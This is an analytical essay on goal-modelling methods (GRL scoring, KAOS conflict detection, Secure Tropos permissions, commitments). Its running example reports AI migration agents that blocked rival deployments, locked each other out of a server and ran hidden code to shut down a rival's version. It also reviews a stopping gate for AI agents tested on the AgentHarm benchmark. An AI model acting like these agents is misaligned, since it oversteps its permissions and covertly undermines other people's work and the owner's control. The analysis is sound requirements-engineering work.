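Denial is calculated with the AND and OR formulas swapped. A "−" link uses the same multiplication, but evidence for the source becomes evidence against the target.

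In the carmaker model, the company increases its return on investment if it increases both its sales volume and its profit per vehicle. One of four ways to increase profit per vehicle is to earn more abroad. In one test, the goal of increasing return on investment had no evidence for it (Sat) and 0.4 against it. A second test changed only one input, so that the yen rises. This supports higher foreign earnings with a weight of 0.8, which gives the profit goal a Sat of 0.8. The sales goal already had a Sat of 1, and the return goal ends with 0.8 for it and 0.4 against it. The version without numbers shows only partial evidence on both sides, not which side is stronger.

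The formulas assume that different pieces of evidence are independent, which would be doubtful for the migration agents because they are copies of one model. If each of two copies has a 50% chance of failing, the formula gives a 25% chance that both fail. But if both fail on the same problems, the true figure could be as high as 50%.

### Adding everything into one score

GRL gives each element a single number from −100 (denied) to 100 (satisfied). The ITU, the United Nations agency that publishes the GRL standard, does not require a particular way of propagating these numbers, so "the GRL algorithm" refers to a common choice. An appendix to the standard includes a quantitative and a qualitative algorithm among its examples. Amyot, Ghanavati and colleagues (2010) explore such procedures further in *Evaluating goal models within the goal‐oriented requirement language*.

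Luo and Amyot, in another paper in the 2011 workshop proceedings, state the quantitative rules as follows:

- AND-refinement: the parent gets the lowest value among its children.
- OR-refinement: the parent gets the highest value among its children.
- Contribution: multiply each source's value by the weight of its link, divide by 100 and add up the results. A total above 100 becomes 100, and a total below −100 becomes −100.
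- Dependency: the depender's value cannot be higher than the dependee's.

If an element has several types of link, the algorithm starts with the refinement, adds the contributions and applies the dependencies last. For example, if the Rust agent's goal scores only 40, its principal's goal, which depends on it, cannot score more than 40, regardless of its other links.

Now suppose the deployment contributes to "service stays available" with a weight of +25 and the blocking with a weight of −75. Both tasks are fully done, so both have the value 100:

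(100 × 25 ÷ 100) + (100 × −75 ÷ 100) = 25 − 75 = −50

The quality is partly denied. Other weights give other results:

| Weight of "deploy new backend" | Weight of "block rival deployments" | Score of "service stays available" |
|---|---|---|
| +25 | −75 | −50 |
| +25 | −100 | −75 |
| +50 | −75 | −25 |
| +75 | −75 | 0 |
| +25 | −25 | 0 |
| +25 | −10 | +15 |

The score can be negative, zero or positive, so whether the service seems to be in trouble depends on the weights. But some comparisons don't depend on them. If the agent deploys its version and leaves the others alone, the score equals the weight of the deployment, and any negative contribution lowers it. An analyst can therefore say that blocking makes the service less available without knowing by how much. She would need trustworthy weights to decide whether some benefit elsewhere is worth the loss.

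A score of 0 can mean either that nothing affects the quality or that strong influences cancel out, as with +75 and −75. In the second case, Giorgini and colleagues' method would show 0.75 for and 0.75 against.

The score also depends on the value given to a task that nobody carries out. If the Rust agent does no blocking and the analyst gives that task a 0, the availability score is 25. If she gives it −100, meaning "denied", the two minus signs cancel, so the task contributes +75 and the score rises to 100. The service would then seem fully available merely because one agent did not attack the others.

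### Starting from the goals

Analysts use forward propagation to answer "what if?" questions. Luo and Amyot liken it to testing, because the analyst tries one choice after another with no guarantee of finding the best. If each of the three migration agents can do or skip each of two tasks, there are already 64 combinations.

In backward analysis, the analyst fixes the values of the goals she cares about, and software looks for choices that would produce them. Luo and Amyot turn each GRL element into a variable and each link into an equation or inequality, then give these to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet all the conditions at once. The analyst can fix the value of any element, at any level of the diagram, and the solver can also look for the highest value a goal can reach.

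Luo and Amyot also tried restricting the tasks at the bottom of the diagram to 0 or 100, so that an agent either carries out a task completely or doesn't do it. This avoids the false score of 100 above. With the original weights, it leaves four possibilities for the migration example:

| Deploy new backend | Block rival deployments | Score of "service stays available" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
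| Yes | No | +25 |
| No | Yes | −75 |
| Yes | Yes | −50 |

If the analyst asks for a score of 25, the solver finds the choice in the second row. If she asks for 50, it finds nothing, and Luo and Amyot's tool displays −101, a value just outside the normal range that means "conflict".

The same value can show that two goals conflict. Suppose the Rust agent also has the goal "Rust version left in place", and blocking is the only task in the diagram that would achieve it. The solver can reach 100 for that goal or 25 for availability, but not both, because the first requires blocking and the second rules it out.

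This conflict depends on which tasks the diagram includes. If the analyst adds "agree with the other agents to leave one version running", the solver may find a solution. Many of the agents in Anthropic's experiment found a solution of this kind, so a result of −101 may mean that the diagram lacks an option. The value also does not identify which link or demand causes the conflict, so the analyst has to relax them one at a time to find out.

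Horkoff and Yu's procedure can also run backwards, and it still depends on a person. The analyst sets a target, such as "service stays available is at least partially satisfied", and the software prompts her to specify which combinations of incoming labels would be enough to meet it. She might accept any combination in which nobody blocks the rival versions. Horkoff and Yu say this analysis is meant to show whether certain goals are achievable, and how or why not.

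Luo and Amyot's prototype for backward analysis solved most average-sized models within several milliseconds, but they often came across combinations of model and starting values that took hours.

### Where the calculations break down

A cycle in the diagram can leave a calculation without a definite result. Suppose the Rust and Go goals in a GRL model each contribute −100 to the other. If both start at 100, the first recalculation changes both to −100, the next changes both back to 100, and the values alternate indefinitely. If one starts at 100 and the other at −100, the values don't change. The result therefore depends on the starting values the analyst chooses, and nothing in the diagram favours one choice over another. Luo and Amyot say that their method supports acyclic models, which have no cycles.

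Giorgini and colleagues' algorithm can handle cycles because its values never fall. Their carmaker model contains a cycle in which General Motors takes sales from Toyota, Toyota from Volkswagen, and Volkswagen from General Motors. When the researchers assumed that sales rose at both rivals, the evidence against General Motors' return on investment rose from 0.2 to 0.6, while the evidence for it stayed at 0.9. The algorithm still finished, but its result does not predict who wins, because all three companies can end up with evidence that their sales will rise.

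The numbers often have no measured basis. Giorgini and colleagues call their carmaker model fictitious and do not derive its weights from data. A probability could still be checked, because a weight of 0.8 means that the target is satisfied in 80% of the cases in which the source is. A GRL weight of −75 has no such interpretation, so two analysts who disagree about it may have no way to settle it. Letier and van Lamsweerde have added probabilities to KAOS models, but Luo and Amyot doubt that many modellers can use that level of precision in practice.

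None of the three methods represents the order of events. In the migration example, the score is −50 whether the agent deploys first or blocks the others first. Under these methods, an agent that locks the others out for two minutes has completed the same task as one that never lets them back in. The analyst can give the shorter lockout a lower value, but then she has to know how the episode went before she can calculate its result. This is a serious limitation for conflicts like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where some lockouts ended in a truce.

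### How far the methods disagree

The methods can give different answers even for one quality and two tasks. In the table below, both tasks are fully done, and the probabilities are the GRL weights divided by 100.

| Weights of the two tasks | Interactive labels | Separate probabilities | GRL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +25 and −75 | The analyst decides | 0.25 for, 0.75 against | −50 |
| +75 and −75 | The analyst decides | 0.75 for, 0.75 against | 0 |
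| +50 and +50 | The analyst decides | 0.50 for, 0 against | 100 |

In the last row, GRL adds two moderate contributions to get complete satisfaction. Giorgini and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the larger of the two values, so a second contribution of the same strength changes nothing. Neither rule is right in general. Adding makes sense for two backup servers, which probably keep a service running better than one, but not for two reports of the same test, which are no better than one.

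Horkoff and Yu (2013), in *Comparison and evaluation of goal-oriented satisfaction analysis techniques*, tested how much the differences between procedures matter on larger models. They ran seven similar procedures from three software tools on models for a media shop, a wireless service and a counselling service, and evaluated three alternatives in each. The procedures differed in how they interpreted the links, resolved conflicting or partial evidence and represented satisfaction. Depending on the structure of the model, the procedures could give different results, which could lead to different recommendations. Horkoff and Yu conclude that analysts should use these techniques only as heuristics for making decisions.

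That conclusion seems right, and the evidence may even make the techniques look more reliable than they are. The study compares the procedures with one another, not with the outcomes of actual choices, so it can show that they disagree but could not have shown that they were correct, even if all seven had agreed. Guidance on choosing between them is also limited. Horkoff and Yu (2011), in *Analyzing Goal Models*, offer guidelines for matching a technique to a purpose, but they base these on their own experience and present them as a starting point for discussion.

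In their comparison, Horkoff and Yu instead recommend studying other possible benefits, such as better models, more knowledge of the subject and easier communication. Their earlier case studies give this some support. When skilled modellers used the interactive procedure on complex cases, it prompted them to ask further questions and improve their models. But novices who used the procedure did not necessarily make more improvements than novices who analysed models in their own way. Horkoff and Yu's 2011 workshop paper reports that the improvements came from examining the model carefully, which either approach could encourage. They also depended on whether people knew the notation, knew the subject and cared about the result.

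## Detecting goals that cannot hold together

Label propagation detects a clash between two goals only after an analyst has drawn a link between them. KAOS (short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied") can detect a clash without that link. The analyst writes each goal as a logical formula and adds the relevant facts about the environment. Software can then check whether any course of events consistent with these facts would satisfy all the goals. The formulas can also express the order of events, which labels and scores do not.

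To do this, KAOS adds temporal operators to ordinary logical words such as "and", "not" and "if".

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next (○) | At the next step | If the water is high, the pump is on at the next step |
| Always (□) | Now and at every later time | The service always answers |
| Eventually (◊) | Now or at some later time | The backend eventually becomes a Rust program |
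| Until (U) | One thing holds until another happens, and the other does happen | The old server runs until the new one is ready |
| Unless (W) | The same, except that the other thing may never happen | The doors stay closed unless the train stops |

"Eventually" can also carry a deadline, such as "within an hour".

Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* separates goals from domain properties, which are facts about the environment. In his train example, keeping the doors shut during travel is a goal, whereas it is a domain property that a train moves exactly when its speed differs from zero. People can negotiate or replace goals, but not domain properties.

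### Goals that a single agent can ensure

KAOS uses "agent" for any active part of a system, including people and devices such as sensors. Most high-level goals need several agents, so the analyst splits them into subgoals until one agent can be responsible for each. A goal assigned to the new software is called a requirement, while one assigned to a person or device outside the software is called an expectation, because the software cannot enforce it.

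Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, illustrate this with a landing plane. The goal is that whenever the plane is moving on the runway, reverse thrust becomes available at the next step. The autopilot cannot be responsible for this because it cannot observe whether the plane is moving on the runway. They therefore replace the goal with three statements:

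- The plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning (an assumption about the environment).
- The wheel sensor sends pulses exactly when the wheels are turning (a goal for the sensor).
- Whenever the sensor sends pulses, reverse thrust becomes available at the next step (a goal for the autopilot).

Together these imply the original goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde say that the assumption is the weak point, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway.

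Letier and van Lamsweerde's test for assigning a goal to an agent is whether the agent can "realise" it. Each agent monitors some variables and controls others. An agent can realise a goal if it has some way of acting, using only those variables, whose possible runs are exactly the histories that the goal allows. Suppose the goal is that a pump's switch is on whenever the water is high. A controller that cannot monitor the water level could satisfy this goal by leaving the switch on permanently. But the goal also allows histories in which the switch is off at low water, so by this test the controller cannot realise it.

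They identify five reasons why a goal may be unrealisable, and state that the list is complete. The examples here are about an agent that looks after a server:

- The agent cannot monitor something the goal mentions. It must install every security patch, but nobody tells it when one is released.
- It cannot control something the goal constrains. It must keep a server running that only another agent can switch on.
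- The goal depends on the future. It must restart the server an hour before each surge in traffic.
- An outside event can make the goal impossible. It must answer every request, including those that arrive during a power cut.
- The goal has no deadline. It must restart the server "eventually", so it can postpone the restart at every step without ever having broken the rule.

KAOS also allows at most one agent to control each variable, to prevent interference. The migration example breaks this rule because all three agents can change which program runs on the backend. When several agents need to control a variable, Letier and van Lamsweerde split it into several variables with one controller each, which here would mean three backends. The modeller could instead give one agent control and make the other two ask it for changes. Both options settle in advance the conflict over authority that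 Anthropic's experiment left open, but only in the model. The agents could still overwrite each other's work unless the access rights on the real machine matched the model.

### Goals that clash only under a condition

Some goals are compatible most of the time. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, introduced the term "divergence" for goals that become inconsistent only under a particular condition, called the boundary condition. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, restate the definition. A boundary condition must meet three requirements:

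- Inconsistency: given the domain properties, the condition and all the goals cannot hold together.
- Minimality: after the removal of any one goal, the condition and the remaining goals can hold together.
- Non-triviality: the condition is not simply the negation of the goals, meaning the statement that at least one of them fails.

Dom stands for the domain properties, BC for the boundary condition and G₁ to Gₙ for the goals. "⊨ false" means that the statements before it lead to a contradiction, and "⊭ false" means that they do not.

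- {Dom, BC, G₁, …, Gₙ} ⊨ false
- {Dom, BC, all the goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false, for every i
- BC ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ)

Minimality ensures that every goal in the set plays a part in the clash. It also rules out impossible conditions, which would contradict anything.

An invented example shows how the definition works. An availability agent must keep a service always answering, and it controls which server receives each request. A patching agent controls restarts, and must restart every running server within an hour of the arrival of any security patch. A human operator decides how many servers run. There are three domain properties:

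- A server does not answer requests while it restarts.
- The service answers exactly when at least one server does.
- If only one server is running, a second cannot join it within the hour.

The goals are compatible when two servers are running, because the patching agent can restart one while the other answers. To find out when they clash, the analyst can negate one goal and work backwards, asking at each step what would bring the failure about:

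1. The availability goal fails if at some time the service does not answer.
2. The service does not answer if no server does.
3. No server answers if only one is running and it restarts.
4. The patching goal forces that restart within an hour if a patch arrives, and no second server can join in time to take over.

The boundary condition is therefore that a patch arrives while only one server is running, written ◊(patch arrives ∧ one server running). Other conditions that look relevant fail one of the tests.

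| Candidate condition | Result |
|---|---|
| A patch arrives | Fails inconsistency, because both goals can still hold if two servers are running |
| The only running server restarts | Fails minimality, because it defeats the availability goal even without the patching goal |
| The service stops answering, or a server goes more than an hour without its restart | Fails non-triviality, because it only says that one of the goals fails |
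| A patch arrives while a single server is running | Passes all three |

A realisability check would have given an earlier but vaguer warning. It would have shown that the availability agent cannot realise its goal because it cannot prevent restarts or power cuts. Divergence analysis shows that a second agent will cause the failure by doing what it should.

### Removing the divergence

Van Lamsweerde lists several ways to deal with anything that defeats a goal, including weakening the goal and giving it to a different agent. The analyst can apply these to a divergence and can also prevent the boundary condition from arising.

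| Tactic | New arrangement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the condition | At least two servers run at all times | The second server costs money |
| Weaken the availability goal | The service may stop for up to five minutes during a security restart | Users notice the interruption |
| Weaken the patching goal | The deadline is a day if only one server is running | An attacker has longer to exploit the flaw |
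| Change the responsible agent | The availability agent takes over the number of servers from the operator | The agent gains the power to spend money |

Replacing the agent works only if the new one can prevent the boundary condition. No agent can keep the service answering while its only server restarts. The availability agent could make sure that a second server is already running when a patch arrives, but only if it can control the number of servers.

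The analyst has to check the goals again after any change. Suppose the operator now keeps two servers running. The goals no longer diverge under the original condition, but the patching agent could restart both servers at once and take the service down. The logical check determines only whether some course of events satisfies every goal, not whether separate agents will find it, so the analyst should also require the servers to restart one at a time. Clashes between the steps of different agents' plans need separate methods.

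### Goals that contradict each other outright

In the migration example, applied here only as an illustration, temporal logic separates three readings of the instruction to migrate the one running backend.

| What the Rust principal wants | Formula | Can the Go principal have the same for Go? |
|---|---|---|
| The backend is a Rust program at some time | ◊ Rust | Yes, if the two versions take turns |
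| However often another version replaces it, Rust comes back | □◊ Rust | Yes, if they keep replacing each other forever |
| The backend becomes a Rust program and stays one | ◊□ Rust | No |

Under the middle reading, an endless turf war would be a success for everyone, so presumably nobody meant it. The last reading is the natural one for a migration. It requires the backend to be in Rust from some time onwards and in Go from some time onwards, so after the later of those two times it would have to be in both.

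This contradiction holds whatever the agents do and whatever else happens, so it needs no boundary condition. Degiovanni and colleagues call this a strong conflict and call a divergence a weak conflict. The analyst should still compare the migration goals in pairs. The set of all three fails the minimality requirement because the Rust and Go goals still contradict each other when the TypeScript goal is removed.

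The remedies are also more limited, because there is no special circumstance to avoid and a different agent would face the same contradiction. Unless separate backends would satisfy the principals, at least two of them have to weaken or give up their goals.

KAOS does not determine who should give way when goals conflict. In *A Pragmatic View on Resolving Conflicts in Goal-oriented Requirements Engineering*, Gambo and Taveter object that van Lamsweerde ascribes goals to a monolithic system. They argue that conflicts are much easier to treat when goals are ascribed to many interacting agents, but they have not yet tested their proposed method. An analyst can partly meet the objection by recording who owns each formula, and can still use the same logic to compare the formulas.

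### Searching for boundary conditions automatically

Working backwards by hand is feasible with two goals and three facts. With dozens of goals, it is easy to miss a condition. Degiovanni and colleagues note that the 1998 method handled only goals that matched a limited set of patterns, and they developed a more general search:

1. Software builds a finite graph, called a tableau, that represents every way in which the goals and domain properties could all hold.
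2. It deletes the parts that contain a contradiction or in which a required event can never happen. If nothing is left, the goals and domain properties contradict each other outright, and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, it looks for conditions that would lead out of the remaining graph, or that would allow a required event to be postponed forever. These are the candidates.
4. It tests the candidates against the definition of a boundary condition and discards those that fail.

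One test case is an elevator. The goal is that whenever someone calls the elevator, the door eventually opens. A domain property adds that the door opens only when the elevator has reached the right floor. The software produced two candidates and rejected one because it contradicted the domain property. The other is a long formula that simplifies to "someone calls the elevator and the door never opens", which is the negation of the goal. The software accepted it because it tests non-triviality by comparing the text of the formulas, so it misses a negation that is written differently.

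Degiovanni and colleagues' main example has a similar problem. A mine pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane, and the obvious boundary condition is high water together with methane. The software generates a broader candidate, which also covers high water with the pump off and methane with the pump on. These two extra cases are ordinary failures of a single goal, though Degiovanni and colleagues count the generality as an advantage. Without the one-step delay in the pump's response, which their worked graph omits, the broader formula again means only that one of the goals fails.

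Generality is still useful up to a point, because a single divergence has countless narrower boundary conditions. For example, "a patch arrives on a Tuesday while a single server is running" also passes all three tests. Listing every such variant would give an analyst far too much to read. But the most general condition is the trivial one. The useful conditions lie somewhere between, and the definition does not distinguish them from the rest. Some newer search methods discard a condition if it captures the same divergence as one already found.

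The tableau method also misses some conflicts, so there may be one even when the software reports none. For example, the goals "from the next step on, the alarm is always on" and "the alarm is off at some time" can both hold only if the alarm is off at the start, so "the alarm is on at the start" is a boundary condition. Degiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses cases like this because its candidates always contain a temporal operator.

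Building the graph takes most of the computing time. Testing each candidate then takes one consistency check with all the goals and another with each goal removed in turn, so 50 candidates in a model with 20 goals would need up to 1,050 checks. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) replaced the graph with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the most promising. They report that it found boundary conditions that related methods cannot generate and handled specifications that those methods could not. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, instead use the form and meaning of the goals to identify the conditions.

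Analsyts can also rank the conditions by how likely they are. Without data, they can count possible histories. Suppose that in each hour a patch either arrives or does not, and that either one server is running or more than one. The boundary condition, a patch arriving while only one server is running, is one of four combinations. If all four were equally likely, it would occur at least once in a day with a probability of 1 − (3/4)²⁴, or 99.9%. Real rates give a very different answer. If 24 patches arrive in a year and a single server is running 5% of the time, the expected number of clashes is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 a year. This also assumes that the two events are independent, which would be wrong if the operator tended to take the second server down on days when patches come out. Counting histories may help to compare conditions, but it is a poor guide to how often each will occur.

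### Obstacles to a single goal

Goals can also fail without any conflict. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) observe that requirements and assumptions about agents are often too ideal, and that some will occasionally fail. They call a condition that defeats a goal an obstacle. In van Lamsweerde's later overview, an obstacle must imply that the goal fails, be consistent with the domain properties, and be something the agents' environment can bring about.

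Aquaplaning is an obstacle to the assumption that a moving plane's wheels are turning. In the patching example, "the only running server restarts" is not a boundary condition, but it is an obstacle to the availability goal because it defeats that goal by itself.

To look for obstacles, the analyst negates a goal and repeatedly splits the negation into possible causes until each is a basic event that could occur. Van Lamsweerde does this for the goal that a train stops at a stop signal. Some of the basic events in his diagram had occurred in reported accidents. One branch led to a new goal of regularly checking that drivers were still responsive.

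Van Lamsweerde calls an obstacle to a security goal a threat if someone causes it deliberately, and the model then includes the attacker's goals. The agents in the migration example at first treated one another as threats, but no defence can remove a contradiction between their instructions.

### Deciding in advance when an agent must stop

An obstacle model covers only the failures somebody thought of. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, extend obstacle analysis to AI agents that may encounter failures nobody anticipated. They describe a medical agent that mistakes a rare but harmless heart irregularity for cardiac arrest and gives the patient an electric shock. The agent meets its requirements, but nothing makes it consider whether calling a caregiver would be safer.

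Their method sets thresholds before deployment for when the agent may continue, when it must switch to a safer course and when a person must take over. It uses two signals. The "surprise" signal switches on when an observation differs by a set margin from every outcome in the KAOS model. The "regret" score runs from 0 to 1:

Score = P × S ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1

P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of prompts the agent has recently sent the user. S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A, where L measures how slowly the user responds, R how often the user refuses and A how often the user abandons the interaction. T is a "trust buffer" that starts at 1 and shrinks after each action, and it shrinks faster when the score is high.

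Suppose a care-home resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, so L = 3. With R = 0.2 and A = 0.1, S is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, the score is 0.27 and the agent continues. After five, with T at 0.6, the score is 0.56, just below the standard threshold of 0.6, at which the agent would have to interrupt what it was doing or switch to a fail-safe mode. At a second, critical threshold, the agent hands control to a person or an emergency service. A high score overrides the surprise signal, so the agent stops even if a broken sensor reports nothing unusual.

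Almohammadi and colleagues define regret as a comparison between the chosen action and a better alternative, but their formula has no term for the alternative. It measures repeated prompting, user resistance and lost trust, which may accompany a bad decision but can also occur without one. The medical agent could give its shock before the regret score had time to rise. The researchers say they have not yet validated the score against data on people's trust.

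They tested the method in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each, with a 70% chance of user resistance at each step. When the surprise sensor froze, the full method had no silent failures, but they occurred in 34% of runs with a fixed trust buffer and 96% with the sensor alone. The full method first intervened after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72.0 for the sensor-only version. Raising the threshold to 0.8 made two of the five safety properties fail in 99% of runs, and the researchers conclude that it should be no higher than 0.7.

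These results show that the formula reacts as designed, and the simulation is a reasonable way to find a badly chosen threshold. The comparison with the sensor-only version is much less informative because it tests a method that depends on a sensor in a scenario where the sensor has stopped working, while frequent user resistance raises the rival score.

The researchers also used AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks with tools. They report using 208 scenarios and seven language models. They applied the gate, the rule that stops an agent when its score is too high, to recorded results afterwards and did not run it inside any agent. In this test, L stood for the severity of the type of harm.

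| Model | Refused before the gate | Refused after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra-550B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hermes-405B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the two models that already refused most requests improved noticeably. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gate raised the number of blocked scenarios from 175 to 189. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the gate amplifies a model's safety training and cannot replace it. They suggest that the other five models finished harmful tasks before the score reached the threshold.

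The severity values make that explanation plausible for some tasks. Cybercrime has an L of 9.5 and copyright an L of 4. With the default settings and no refusals or abandoned interactions, the cybercrime score passes 0.6 at the second tool call. The copyright score doesn't pass it until the seventh, so a short copyright task could end before then.

Another possible explanation, which the study cannot rule out, is that the gate failed on some models because they had no tools to call. The researchers graded Claude Haiku 4.5 by whether it called harmful tools. According to their text, they sent the other six models plain chat messages and searched the replies for words of refusal, but their results table marks GPT-OSS-120B as graded by tool calls too. If the table is right, the two models that improved are exactly the two that had tools, and the gate had no tool calls to count on the others.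 The researchers also acknowledge that the chat method understates how often those models refused, because it counts "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance.

The number of scenarios is also uncertain. The paper describes 44 harmful behaviours in four variants each, which makes 176, not 208. Claude Haiku 4.5's figures fit 208, but the other models' percentages fit 176, so the rows may not cover the same tasks. A gate that can only add refusals also should not have lowered the figure for Llama-3.2-3B, although the change is only one scenario.

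Almohammadi and colleagues present this as evidence of feasibility and leave multi-agent systems to future work. In the migration example, a score like theirs might make one agent pause when the others kept undoing its changes, but the agent could not tell from the score why they were doing so.

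## Modelling permission, commitment and obligation

KAOS can prove that the Rust and Go goals contradict each other, but not which should take priority, because that depends partly on authority. In the migration example, each agent can change the backend and has a principal who wants it changed, so a model of only wants and abilities can't distinguish between the three. The model also has to include who was entitled to order the change. If only the Go principal was, the other two agents are interfering with her project, even if they follow their own instructions faithfully. Anthropic used none of the methods below, so applying them to this example is again an illustration.

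### Wanting, being able and being entitled

Tropos is a method for developing agent-based software that starts from i* diagrams, and Secure Tropos extends it to security. In *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation*, Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2005) revised Secure Tropos after a large case study on Italian privacy law. They had found its concepts too coarse, partly because organisations often have to give tasks and permissions to people they do not trust. *An Ontology for Secure Socio-Technical Systems* (Massacci, Mylopoulos and Zannone, 2007) describes the Secure Tropos modelling language, SI* (short for "Secure i*"), which uses "service" to mean any goal, task or resource.

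| Relation | Meaning | In the migration example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An actor wants a service | The Rust principal wants someone to replace the backend |
| Provide | An actor is able to deliver it | The Rust agent can replace the backend |
| Own | An actor has full authority over it | The backend's owner decides who may replace it |
| Delegation of execution | One actor makes another responsible for delivering it | The Rust principal tells her agent to replace the backend |
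| Delegation of permission | One actor entitles another to deliver or use it | The owner authorises the Go principal to replace the backend |
| Trust of execution | One actor believes that another will deliver it | The Rust principal expects her agent to finish |
| Trust of permission | One actor believes that another will not misuse it | The owner expects the Go principal to do only what she authorised |

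Massacci and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of delegation with a bank. A clerk requests a customer's data from the bank's IT system and cares only that the data arrive. The customer permits the system to supply the data and cares that nobody misuses them. According to Giorgini and colleagues, an i* dependency covers only the clerk's kind of delegation and assumes trust.

Different kinds of trust also spread differently between a service and its parts. If an owner trusts an agent to carry out a whole migration, the rules imply that she trusts it to carry out each step. Trust of permission spreads in the opposite direction, from a part to the whole, because an agent that keeps to the few actions needed for one step also stays within the longer list for the migration. This follows from the definition, but it is risky to act on, because an owner may trust an agent not to abuse the power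 to restart one program and still have good reason not to give it the whole server.

### Finding a duty without a permission

To check a model, engineers translate the diagram into logical facts, and a solver applies rules to them. Anything the solver cannot derive counts as false, so an actor has no permission unless it owns the service or a chain of delegations leads back to an owner. These are the main rules, where X and Y are actors, S is a service and "←" means "if":

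- aim(X, S) ← request(X, S)
- aim(X, S) ← delegate(exec, Y, X, S) ∧ aim(Y, S)
- in_charge(X, S) ← aim(X, S) ∧ provide(X, S)
- has_perm(X, S) ← own(X, S)
- has_perm(X, S) ← delegate(perm, Y, X, S) ∧ has_perm(Y, S)
- fulfil(X, S) ← in_charge(X, S) ∧ has_perm(X, S)

Suppose the owner has authorised only the Go principal, who has passed the permission to her agent. With "replace the backend" as S, the solver checks the Rust agent as follows:

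1. The Rust principal requests S, so she aims for it.
2. She has delegated its execution to the Rust agent, so the agent aims for it too.
3. The agent is able to replace the backend, so it is in charge of S.
4. Any actor in charge of a service needs permission for it.
5. The agent does not own S, and nobody with permission has passed it on. Nor does the agent have permission for a larger service that includes S. The solver concludes that it has no permission.
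6. The agent needs a permission that it lacks, so the solver reports an error.

Massacci and colleagues also use two checks on each request. The first tests whether someone able to do the work will fulfil it, and the second tests whether that actor also has permission. The agent can do what the Rust principal requests but lacks permission, so her request passes the first check and fails the second. She cannot fix this by authorising the agent herself, because the solver also reports anyone who passes on a permission they do not have.

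Another check finds permissions an actor does not need. Suppose the owner also lets all three agents control other users' access to the server. If the migration does not require this, the solver reports the permission as unnecessary. If the owner had then withdrawn those rights on the real machine, the agents could not have used them to lock each other out.

SI* cannot settle every dispute over authority. If the owner authorises all three agents, or if the model has two owners who authorise different agents, every agent has permission. None of the ten checks that Massacci and colleagues list would detect that these authorisations clash. SI* also has no relation for forbidding an action, although a later extension of Secure Tropos, the *Aniketos Socio-technical Security Modeling Language*, lets an actor forbid the further delegation of a goal.

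### The life of a commitment

A commitment is a relationship between two agents, whereas a goal is private to one agent and a permission does not oblige anyone to act. Chopra, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about Agents and Protocols via Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds.

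Suppose the Rust agent has locked out the Go agent, whose hidden code keeps shutting down the Rust version. The Go agent offers a truce:

C(Go agent, Rust agent, access restored by 14:00, hidden code removed by 14:30)

| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The Go agent sends the offer | Active, but conditional |
| The Rust agent restores access at 13:50 | Detached, meaning that the Go agent now owes the result unconditionally |
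| The Go agent removes the code at 14:20 | Discharged |
| Alternatively, the code is still there at 14:30 | Violated |

If the Rust agent does not restore access by 14:00, the commitment expires and nobody has broken a promise. The Rust agent can also release the Go agent from the commitment. The Go agent can cancel it, but cancelling after the Rust agent has done its part normally counts as a violation.

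Some promises commit the debtor to keeping a condition true, so the debtor is never finished. The Rust agent, for example, needs the others to leave its version running, not just to remove their code once. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) formalises promises of this kind.

### Testing whether commitments support a goal

Chopra and colleagues test an agent's goals against the commitments available to it. In their example, a bookseller named Rob wants to sell a book, which requires four things, only one of which he can do himself.

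| What Rob needs | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The customer pays | Rob promises to deliver the book if the customer pays |
| The bank confirms the payment | The bank promises confirmation if the customer pays |
| Someone pays for shipping | Rob can do this himself |
| The book arrives | The shipper promises delivery if Rob pays for shipping |

A commitment can support a goal in two ways. As a debtor, Rob offers something in return for what he wants, which gives the customer a reason to pay. As a creditor, he can rely on a promise by the bank or the shipper only if he can meet its condition himself or another commitment supports that condition. Since the four needs are supported, the sale is supported too.

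The test fails if the shipper also requires insurance that Rob cannot buy. The test can also reveal a conflict between goals. If Rob also wants to evade tax, and the bank's confirmation makes that impossible, the commitments do not support both goals together.

"Support" does not mean that Rob will succeed, because the bank may never make the promise. Chopra and colleagues say he can only hope that it will. Their method also checks whether an agent's goals and abilities allow it to keep a promise it makes.

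In the migration example, the Rust agent can install its version but needs the other two agents to promise to leave it there. The Go agent's goal model would show that keeping this promise prevents Go from being in service, so the agent cannot support both the promise and its goal. It can make a credible promise only if it gives up the goal, as the Go and TypeScript agents did when they conceded the codebase. This does not settle whether they were entitled to concede, because the goals came from their principals.

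### Obligations, prohibitions and their conflicts

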